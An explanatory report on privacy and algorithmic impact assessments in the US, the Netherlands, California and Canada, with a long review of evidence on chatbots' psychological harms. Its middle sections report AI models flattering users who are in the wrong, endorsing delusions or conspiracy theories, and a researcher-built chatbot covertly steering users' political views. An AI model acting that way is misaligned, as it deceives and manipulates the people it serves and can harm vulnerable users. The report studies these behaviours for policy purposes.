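The contrast between the departments was already less clear by 2006. According to Route Fifty's *State to DHS* (2006), State Department officials who had been through the passport controversy were warning Homeland Security against putting long-range radio chips in a new border card. Homeland Security insisted on the chips, even though its privacy office had just issued a technical committee's report condemning their use to track people. State Department officials had learned about the risks from the public controversy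 rather than from their department's assessment, and Homeland Security didn't change its mind despite having a strong privacy office.

Homeland Security dropped the chips in the visitor forms in 2007 because the chips could not show that the person leaving was the one who had arrived. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that privacy assessments greatly helped to expose this weakness. But tests at the border had also found the chips unreliable, so the plan might have failed anyway. Two cases are too few to establish which of the three reasons mattered most, and part of the account comes from an interview with Kelly.

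### How many assessments agencies completed

Homeland Security's thorough work on US-VISIT was unusual, even within that department. In OMB's report for 2006, which relied on agencies' own figures, 16% of the systems that needed an assessment had no complete or current one. The share was 76% at Homeland Security, 63% at the Department of Defense and 52% at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The State Department reported assessments for 151% of its systems, apparently because it had used different terms from the other agencies. Half of the assessments listed on its website were not available there.

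These figures count documents. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found further problems when it looked at particular programmes. Homeland Security had not assessed the privacy risks of ADVISE, a tool for finding patterns in large collections of data. The FBI had written no assessment for a data-mining project, though its own rules required one. The tax service and two other agencies had assessed their data-mining projects, but the assessments did not adequately address what the law required.

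Those audits date from 2005 and 2007, and agencies may have improved since. But in 2008 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told the Senate that most of the State Department's assessments were one or two pages long, while Homeland Security's ran to 25 or 35 (CDT (2008)). A long assessment can also lack substance, as environmental statements have shown, but two pages leave little room to discuss threats, alternatives and reasons.

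### How paperwork replaces the work

Sociologists of law call it symbolic compliance when an organisation adopts the visible signs of obeying a law but does little to achieve the law's purpose. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer questions about welfare benefits. The law requires the city to consider privacy but does not define how much consideration is enough. The city assigns the assessment to a records officer who has no power to delay the purchase. The officer is unsure what a good assessment looks like, so he copies one from a neighbouring city and changes the names. Bamberger and Mulligan cite research showing that organisations tend to imitate each other in this way when their goals are vague and success is hard to measure. An inspector who has little technical training and forty assessments to read checks that the officer has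 completed every box. The city learns that a completed form is enough, so it asks for nothing more next time, and the neighbouring city may copy the new form in turn.

The State Department's passport assessment fits this account, and so does a government scoreboard that counted assessments without judging them. The account may also explain why harms without an agreed measure are especially likely to be described in standard wording. The inspector can ask for proof that the city encrypts its records, but has no way to test the statement that the chatbot "may cause some users anxiety".

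But Homeland Security produced a serious assessment under the same vague law, with equally little attention from the courts and OMB. The risk of symbolic compliance therefore depends on who does the assessment and who reads it. A checklist also isn't always a failure. For the campsite booking system, a list that makes somebody switch on encryption and delete old records may be all that visitors need.

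### The Dutch government and Microsoft

A purchaser can make an assessment matter by withholding approval. SLM Rijk, the Dutch government office that deals with Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud service, did a data protection assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that helps staff with tasks such as summarising and drafting text. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) reports on this assessment and a separate one on fundamental rights.

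The data protection assessment, published in December 2024, identified four high risks. SLM and SURF, which buys technology for Dutch universities and research institutes, then negotiated with Microsoft. In a letter to the government, the company promised to explain by 4 April 2025 how it applied its privacy principle to its AI systems, and proposed regular meetings until then. One issue was how accurately Copilot wrote about real people.

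By September 2025 Microsoft had taken measures to reduce all four risks, according to *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) by Privacy Company, the consultancy that carried out the reassessment. The consultancy now counted two medium and nine low risks, but still did not clear the product for everyone. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* (2025) describes the negotiations as extensive. According to a Microsoft manager, a further review in May 2026 left the advice unchanged, and public bodies can use Copilot if they do so responsibly (Kimmijser, *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, 2026).

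This is a stronger result than a well-written document, because Microsoft, a very large supplier, responded to the assessors' findings. The assessors worked for the customers, who could advise a whole country's ministries and universities not to use Copilot. Few organisations have that much bargaining power. A single school with the same findings would probably have to accept Microsoft's terms or do without the product.

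The result is still a change in risk ratings, not a measurement of what happened to anyone. All eleven remaining risks are also data protection risks. If Copilot invents a criminal record for a student, the assessment covers it as a problem with the accuracy of personal data. But it would miss a civil servant becoming worse at reading long reports after relying on Copilot's summaries for two years, because no personal data has been mishandled.

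### When the data is secure and the person is not

Data protection assessors can trace a piece of personal data from when a company collects it to when it deletes it, and ask at each step who can see it. Harm from what the company does to people with the data is harder to trace this way.

For example, a company that runs a companion chatbot could encrypt every conversation, restrict its employees' access and delete records after a year. An assessor who checks how the data is handled would find no problem with these measures. But the chatbot could still use what a lonely user has told it to identify which messages keep that user talking until three in the morning. Encryption would protect the conversations from thieves without changing how those messages affect the user.

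A regulator can address this by naming such harms in its rules, as California tried to do. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) set out risk assessments for businesses and listed psychological harms, including anxiety, shame, fear and "feelings of violation", among the impacts they might consider. The draft gave three examples. Two concerned the release of private information, namely intimate images and purchases of pregnancy tests or emergency contraception. In the third, a company regularly showed alcohol advertisements to someone who visited websites about substance abuse. The harm in that case comes entirely from how the company uses what it knows, without any leak.

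The final rules, which took effect on 1 January 2026, still list psychological harm but omit the alcohol example. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains only that the example was "not necessary for additional clarity at this time". Both remaining examples concern disclosure. The list is not exhaustive, so a company may still consider targeted advertising of this kind, but the rules no longer give it as an example.

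A less visible change probably matters more. A company must still identify the harms and benefits of what it plans to do, but no longer has to record them in the report that regulators can demand. Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, call this distinction critical. The report must cover the purpose of the processing, the types of data, their sources and recipients, the safeguards and the people who approved it. A regulator may be able to guess from the safeguards which harms a company considered, but a company that barely thought about psychological harm could produce the same report as one that studied it closely.

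| | Draft, November 2024 | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological harm | On the list, with three examples | On the list, with two examples |
| Harms and benefits | Company must document them | Company must identify them but can leave them out of its report |
| Link between safeguards and harms | Company must explain how each safeguard reduces the harm | No explanation needed |
| Processing whose risks outweigh its benefits | Prohibited | Restricting or prohibiting it is the "goal" of the assessment |
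| Regular filing with the regulator | A short version of each assessment | The number of assessments and the types of data |
| Profiling for behavioural advertising | Triggers an assessment | Not a trigger in itself |

The regulator also removed a trigger that covered the training of generative AI models. A companion app may still need an assessment for another reason, such as processing medical information. Companies have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that began before the rules took effect, and the first filings are due in April 2028, so nobody can yet judge the assessments themselves.

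The regulator said it made most of these cuts to make the rules simpler for businesses to implement. It did not argue that psychological harm was too hard to measure. It estimated that the revised draft would save businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, or 64% of the earlier cost, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025), a law firm's commentary. That is a substantial benefit if most of the assessments would have been boilerplate.

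Colorado requires more in its privacy rules, which are separate from its repealed AI law. Their text, reproduced by ANA (2024), an advertising trade body, also lists psychological harm. Privacy World notes that companies must document how they weighed risks against benefits, although they may be able to claim legal privilege over the result.

### Free speech and the assessment of harm to children

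Privacy World's commentary offers another explanation for California's cuts. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and requiring a company to write down whether its product does more harm than good forces it to give an opinion. A list of the data it collects is closer to a statement of fact. Leaving the harms and benefits out of the report therefore makes the rules easier to defend in court.

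California had already faced this problem with its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which required online businesses to write a data protection impact assessment for each feature that children were likely to use. Despite its name, the assessment went well beyond the handling of data. According to the digital rights group EFF, it had to address, among other things, whether the feature's design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content.

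NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, sued before the act took effect, and a federal court blocked all of it in September 2023. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted most of that order but kept the assessment requirement blocked. The judges found that the requirement failed strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, according to Privacy World's *The Future of the CA Age Appropriate Design Code Act* (2026). NetChoice welcomed the ruling and said the state had tried to turn companies into "roving censors". It argued that a company that has to report that lawful material might harm children, and plan how to reduce that harm, will remove the material for adults as well.

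The objection has some force when the supposed harm comes from what people read. A website might delete frank discussions of suicide or sexuality, including ones that help teenagers, so that its assessment lists fewer risks. The objection is weaker for features such as endless feeds or midnight alerts, which can keep a child awake whatever the content. California required a single document to cover both kinds of harm.

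In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), issued on 12 March, the Ninth Circuit again narrowed the order against the act. The assessment requirement remains blocked, as McGinn (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age Appropriate Design Code Are Effective*. Some limits on the use of children's data and on "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users) also remain blocked, because the judges found their wording too vague. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) concludes that several of the act's other duties can take effect while the case continues. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned that even these might go unenforced for some time, since California had agreed to wait during an earlier round of the case.

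EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* points out that California's legislature could rewrite the vague provisions and keep their substance. The assessment requirement would be harder to fix by rewording, because the court objected to making companies give their views on harm at all. Federal agencies' privacy assessments don't raise this problem, since the government is writing about its own systems. An assessment like the Dutch one, in which the customer studies the product and writes the report, wouldn't raise it either.

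## How strong is the evidence of behavioural and psychological harm from AI?

A privacy assessor can approve a companion chatbot without asking how it affects lonely users. How much this matters depends on whether, and how badly, chatbots harm people. Researchers have studied five alleged harms: emotional dependence, reinforced delusion or suicidal thinking, distorted judgement, manipulation, and loss of skill. Randomised experiments provide good evidence of some small effects. The evidence is much weaker for the most serious harms, partly because they are too rare for an experiment of typical size to detect.

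### Dependence and loneliness

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the team adjusted for their starting scores.

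But participants decided for themselves how long to talk. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer, so heavy use could be a result of loneliness rather than a cause. The team did randomly assign the type of conversation, but the effects were small and mixed. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but also slightly less dependent. Average use was only about five minutes a day, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion all evening.

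In a British trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of an open model to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking". The warm versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences of their own. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 adults one version to talk to every weekday for four weeks. When conversations ended, people with a warm version reported more sadness than people with a cold one, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Over the month, they came to find the warm versions less engaging but became sadder to leave them. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependence. They estimate that for every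 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern.

The trial found no effect of warmth on emotional or social health, as measured by standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and well-being. People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot's design can increase attachment, but it does not show that the attachment harmed anyone over four weeks.

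Attachment could still do harm by replacing something better. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by blocking 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States from more than thirty AI assistants, for either two weeks or a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move a person from the middle of a loneliness ranking to about the 46th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be close to zero or nearly twice as large as this estimate.

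People in the two-week group also met others in person more often, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. These changes came even though 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, not for company. Their emotional state and general well-being did not change. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they got AI back, although by then about three in ten participants had stopped answering the surveys.

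Participants knew how long they had gone without AI, which may have influenced their answers. The trial also included only people who had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week. People who would have refused that offer may be the ones who depend on AI the most.

### Benefits, and which came first

Other experiments found that companion chatbots help lonely people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Consumer Research, reports that talking to a companion app relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that in the same research the app relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did. It also describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion reported better well-being than students who didn't.

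In another experiment that the review describes, texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting daily with an AI. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. De Freitas, one of the researchers behind the consumer study, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that chatbots for young or elderly users would need careful instructions and perhaps regulation.

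These results can be consistent with Zhao and colleagues' trial. A conversation with a chatbot may comfort someone who would otherwise have spent the evening alone, while a chatbot that answers every question at work removes a reason to speak to a colleague. The choice of baseline matters here, as it did for roads and woodland. An assessor who compares a companion app with being alone will record a benefit, but may record a loss if the comparison is with a phone call to a sister.

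Surveys cannot easily separate the effect of chatbots on loneliness from the effect of loneliness on chatbot use. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they later felt.

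Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research that found lower well-being among people with few social contacts who seek emotional support from AI companions. The chatbots may have lowered their well-being, or people who already felt worse may have been more likely to confide in a chatbot.

### Delusions and suicidal thinking

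OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Also about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and these groups overlap. With the 800 million weekly users reported that autumn, those percentages come to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

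The estimates count people who were in crisis, whatever the cause. Many would have been ill without ChatGPT, and it may have directed some of them towards help. Working out how many people ChatGPT harmed would require knowing how many similar people who don't use it have a crisis in the same week.

Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 630 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag about 1,000 people by mistake, so most of its alerts would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that small differences in method can change its figures significantly.

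Anthropic used an AI classifier to rate 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). In 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, it found that Claude's replies had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This category includes confirming a delusion, such as the belief that the government is plotting against the user, but also inventing information. In 0.048%, or about one in 2,100, it found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. Some users came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and took action in the real world.

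The first of these rates would amount to 76,000 conversations a day on a service that handled 100 million. To protect privacy, the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see how a user was before it or what happened later. They think they probably undercounted actual distortion, since a person who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back to say so. The classifier could also have mistaken a long-standing delusion for one that Claude had strengthened.

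In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average, so user ratings would not have revealed the problem.

Families have taken the most serious cases to court. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 news report of one such suit, which alleges that the companion app Character.AI is responsible for a teenager's suicide. Filing a suit does not establish what caused a death. A trial could provide good evidence about one user, because it can bring out a full chat history and testimony about the person's earlier health, which is more than most researchers get to see. But it would not show how common such cases are.

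There is good evidence that many people in crisis talk to chatbots, and that chatbots sometimes endorse their delusions. How often this causes or worsens illness is unknown.

### Flattery and judgement

When Claude's replies risked distorting reality, it was most often by agreeing with the user too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The evidence for its short-term effects is among the strongest for any psychological harm from AI.

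In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often models are sycophantic. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. Eleven leading models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

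The team then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. People with the sycophantic model became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The researchers assigned the models at random, so they can attribute the difference to the model. The sycophantic model agreed with users about as often as leading commercial systems do, so the experiment did not exaggerate the behaviour.

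The experiment measured what people intended to do immediately after one conversation. Some may have apologised later anyway. Some of those who felt "in the right" may have been correct, and greater conviction is a harm only when the conviction is mistaken.

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for longer-term effects in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. Those who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their real-world social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people and reported similar moods. In a separate study of 500 people who tried all three styles, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic AI, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to.

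A 0.19-point drop in satisfaction would hardly count as serious harm to one person. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that such effects could add up across hundreds of millions of users. But nobody knows whether the drop grows with further use, levels off, or disappears when people stop.

### Manipulation

Chatbots can be very persuasive when set up to argue a case. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. In experiments like these, however, researchers pay people to have the conversation.

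Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under more ordinary conditions. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 voters spent a month getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone), but only when a conversation gave it a natural opening. Other participants used an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

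Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the effect on this question may have been zero. A single open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

This is strong evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change millions of users' politics through everyday chat. The main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

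Covert persuasion had a larger effect when the subject did come up. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which covertly presented social media favourably to half of them. This shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign on views of basic income. More than half of the change remained three weeks later.

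The result may therefore not apply to other kinds of manipulation. For example, a company that sets up a companion chatbot to prolong conversations has an opportunity to manipulate users every time they try to leave, whatever the topic. The trial also covered only one policy, which few voters feel strongly about. The researchers chose it because they expected views on it to be easy to change, so the small effect is more reassuring about political persuasion.

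### Loss of skill

The best evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for bowel growths that could become cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors get worse at working without AI after becoming used to it.

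Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4%. If the AI caused the fall, the harm is serious. But the study was not randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

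A later study in Norway did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had the AI and in 27.2% after they lost it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors showed no significant change either, but they were still learning, so extra practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

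The Norwegian study makes a large general effect less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller one. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%. The AI also hadn't helped those doctors find more polyps while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it much.

Both teams could do this research because hospitals already record how often doctors find growths. No similar records exist of how well civil servants read long reports or how well teenagers write essays. The evidence on lost skills is therefore best for skills that were already being measured, and we can infer little from it about where the losses are greatest.

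### Why a rare harm needs a huge trial

An assessor who wants to detect these harms before a product's release has a problem of numbers. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people a study needs in each of two groups:

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two rates the study compares, and d is the difference between them. A study of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

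Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 5% of qualified men and 10% of qualified women. The average rate is 0.075 and the difference is 0.05, so the number of people needed in each group to detect the difference is 16 × 0.075 × 0.925 / 0.0025 = 444. An employer could test the program on 444 qualified men and 444 qualified women from its old files without exposing anyone to harm.

Now suppose a chatbot raises the share of its users who have a severe psychiatric crisis in a year from 0.10% to 0.12%. The average rate is 0.0011 and the difference is 0.0002, so n is about 440,000. To detect this increase, the developer would have to follow 440,000 people who use the chatbot and 440,000 who don't for a year. Among 100 million users, the same increase would mean 20,000 more people in crisis a year.

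| Rates compared | People needed in each group | Extra people affected among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 444 | 5 million |
| 0.10% and 0.20% | About 24,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.10% and 0.15% | About 80,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.10% and 0.12% | About 440,000 | 20,000 |

The required number grows so quickly because the rule divides by the square of the difference. The crisis rates in the example are invented, but the rule gives realistic sample sizes. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,376 colonoscopies in each phase of their study to detect a rise in the polyp detection rate from 30% to 35%, and the rule gives 1,404.

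By this standard, all the chatbot trials described here are tiny. If 0.10% of people have a severe crisis in a year, we would expect fewer than one crisis among the 2,028 people who talked to the British chatbot for four weeks. A finding of "no effect on well-being" in such a trial is evidence about common, moderate changes but provides almost no evidence about suicide or psychosis. Researchers also have to protect their participants. Kirk and colleagues monitored theirs throughout, and researchers who step in when someone becomes unwell may prevent the harm they are trying to measure.

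### Other obstacles before release

Many of these effects take time to appear. In the British trial, a single conversation with a warm chatbot made no difference to people's interest in AI companionship a month later, but four weeks of conversations increased it. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more in people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily minutes of use made no difference. If loneliness builds up over years of use, a few weeks of testing before launch will not detect it.

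Averages can also hide a harmed minority. Suppose a companion app makes 98% of its users slightly happier, by 0.05 standard deviations, and the other 2% much unhappier, by a full standard deviation. Average happiness would rise, so a trial could report a small benefit. To find the 2%, an assessor has to know whom to look for, and findings so far conflict. The Stanford research found lower well-being among companion users with few social contacts, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy affected people with weak social ties no more than anyone else.

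Few researchers have measurements from before people began using chatbots, like those psychologists took at Three Mile Island before the restart. Once a chatbot is released, non-users become scarce, and those who remain may be unusual in other ways. A third of the participants in the British trial had already turned to AI for company or emotional support in the year before the trial. Zhao and colleagues point out that a trial introducing people to a chatbot can study only new users. To study existing users, they had to take AI away from them, and their comparison group kept its AI for all but one day.

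The companies also hold most of the data. Only OpenAI could count signs of psychosis among ChatGPT's users, and only Anthropic could search 1.5 million of Claude's conversations. Outsiders cannot repeat either analysis, and both companies had an interest in the result. Velez and colleagues avoided this problem by building their own chatbot, but had to pay people to use it. Even a company with every chat log doesn't normally have its users' medical records, and there are good privacy reasons why it shouldn't. To find out whether a conversation came before or after a breakdown, somebody would have to link the chat logs to medical records, with the users' consent.

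These obstacles affect some measurements more than others. Cheng and colleagues needed no volunteers to measure how often eleven models sided with someone who was in the wrong, and a developer could run the same test before release. The British trial measured loneliness and depression with existing standard questionnaires. A developer that had measured neither flattery nor loneliness could not fairly blame a lack of tools. The obstacles are a better excuse for not knowing how many users its chatbot would push into a crisis.

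## What do algorithmic impact assessments measure?

Much of the detail in algorithmic impact assessments concerns how a system handles data and whether it treats groups equally. Canada's version also covers health and well-being, but officials address both with one rating and a short explanation. The harms covered in more detail tend to be easier to test for. Bias in a hiring program, for example, is much easier to test for than a rise in psychiatric crises among a chatbot's users.

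### From harms to "impacts"

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that impacts are only proxies for harm. An impact is a standard measurement that institutions have agreed to act on, whereas a harm happens to a particular person in particular circumstances. For instance, an environmental assessor estimates how much of a toxin will reach the groundwater, but the harm is that a child who drinks the water falls behind at school. Connecting the two takes a chemist to trace the toxin, a doctor to explain what it does to the body and a psychologist to study how exposed children learn. If only the chemist is involved, the impact is measured only as the toxin's concentration in the water.

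Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), by some of the same researchers, applies the distinction between impacts and harms to hiring. A difference in a program's error rates for men and women is an impact, and the harm is that somebody unfairly loses the chance of a job.

A child-welfare system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows how much a proxy can differ from the harm it stands for. The system helps staff decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate by predicting whether somebody will report the child again and whether officials will place the child in foster care. Metcalf and colleagues draw on the writer Virginia Eubanks, who points out that neither event is abuse. Both depend on how neighbours, teachers and officials behave. The system could therefore predict both events accurately and still miss an abused child whose family nobody reports, while giving high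 scores to families that officials already watch closely.

Their other case is a human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned in 2018 on its role in Myanmar. The consultants listed effects on rights such as security, privacy and free expression. According to Metcalf and colleagues, they did not mention the refugee crisis that Facebook was accused of worsening, in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. Difficulty of measurement doesn't explain this grave omission, because aid agencies can count refugees. The consultants followed a framework built around abstract rights, and their client had an obvious interest in the result.

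Metcalf and colleagues write that assessors are most likely to detect the impacts with the best-developed metrics, which for algorithms are statistical differences between groups. In the United States, researchers have concentrated on the groups that employment discrimination law protects, partly because companies want to limit their liability and agencies want to show that they comply. The law therefore influenced which harms became measurable.

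They also describe a circular problem they call the "assessor's regress". To know whether an assessment has found all the important harms, somebody needs a list of them, and the usual way to draw up that list is to do an assessment. They propose that people with different knowledge, including behavioural scientists and the people the system affects, agree on what to measure. An outside body that can order changes should then receive the result. They accept that no such group will foresee every harm.

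### When the company holds the pen

*An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) focuses more on who carries out the assessment. A law requiring companies to assess their algorithms would aim to make developers consider social effects before they build a system, and to create records that regulators could learn from later.

In Selbst's view, assessments are most useful when a project's effects are unknown and hard to measure, its builders have the expertise to estimate them but too little incentive to do so, and the public has no other way to find out. A new companion chatbot fits this description well. But the builders then have to do the assessment, which gives them a lot of discretion. An engineer who writes "some users may become dependent" helps the company's designers, but may also give a future plaintiff evidence against the company. Selbst expects the pressure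 to avoid liability and make a profit to make assessments less useful for improving design, except at companies that feel a social obligation to do more than comply. Regulators can still learn something from the records, even if they are incomplete.

Selbst, like Metcalf and colleagues, expects companies to interpret the rules in their own favour, but they disagree about the value of an imperfect assessment. Selbst regards it as a step towards better-informed regulation. Metcalf and colleagues argue that there is no real accountability unless an outside body can demand changes, and that a seemingly complete assessment can hide the harms it leaves out.

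Selbst's more hopeful view depends on what companies write down. Regulators will learn a lot about error rates if a company records them for five years, but they can't find out afterwards how its users' moods changed if the company never recorded that. Open questions help, because a developer who has to explain why the team chose a design may mention something that no regulator thought to ask about. A tick-box form can cover only the problems that its designers already knew about. California's final privacy rules weaken even Selbst's second goal, because companies can leave the harms they identified out of the report that regulators can demand.

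Selbst also acknowledges that lawmakers may get only one chance to regulate, and that if they use it on assessments, stronger rules may never follow.

### How Canada turns answers into a score

Canada's questionnaire has 65 risk questions in six areas, worth up to 169 points in total. The table compares the current maximum for each area with the points one real system received under an earlier version of the form.

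| Area | Questions now | Maximum points now | Points for an employment insurance system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 0 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 9 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 18 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 30 |

The total as a percentage of the maximum determines the impact level. Up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. The 41 questions on mitigation have a separate maximum of 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of those points can deduct 15% from its risk score.

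Suppose a system scores 90 risk points. That is 53% of 169, which puts it in Level III. If it also earns enough mitigation points, the department multiplies 90 by 0.85 to get 76.5, which is 45% and therefore Level II. This matters because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but the mitigation points come from measures such as audit trails, data checks and privacy work, which may not reduce the harm that produced the high score.

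Questions about data can also contribute more points than all the questions about impact. Governments have good reasons to worry about personal data, but this weighting means the level can depend more on where the information came from than on what happens to people.

Psychological harm could appear in two of the impact ratings, one for "health and well-being" and one that combines equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. Officials choose a rating and explain it. They also state how long the decision's effects will last and whether they are reversible. A careful official could use these answers to report that a wrongly refused benefit could cause months of anxiety, but the questions don't require anyone to measure that anxiety.

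### What officials wrote

The system in the table's last column helps Canada's employment insurance programme with a backlog. When new information arrives about an old claim, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 of these tasks arise each year. A machine learning model predicts whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close the cases where the model predicts no change.

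Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* put this system in Level I, the lowest level, where it needed no peer review. The department gave the system 30 points, including four for using personal information, four for combining several sources of data, four for connecting to other computer systems, and one for health and well-being, where it recorded "little to no impact".

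The department justified its well-being rating by saying that the model would let officers focus on tasks that affect clients. It gave the same explanation, word for word, for the system's effect on ecosystems. It used another passage, about reducing the backlog, to justify its ratings for rights, for dignity and autonomy, and for how long the effects would last. The department consulted nobody outside the federal government. It answered "no" when asked whether its clients were particularly vulnerable, although they had claimed benefits after losing work.

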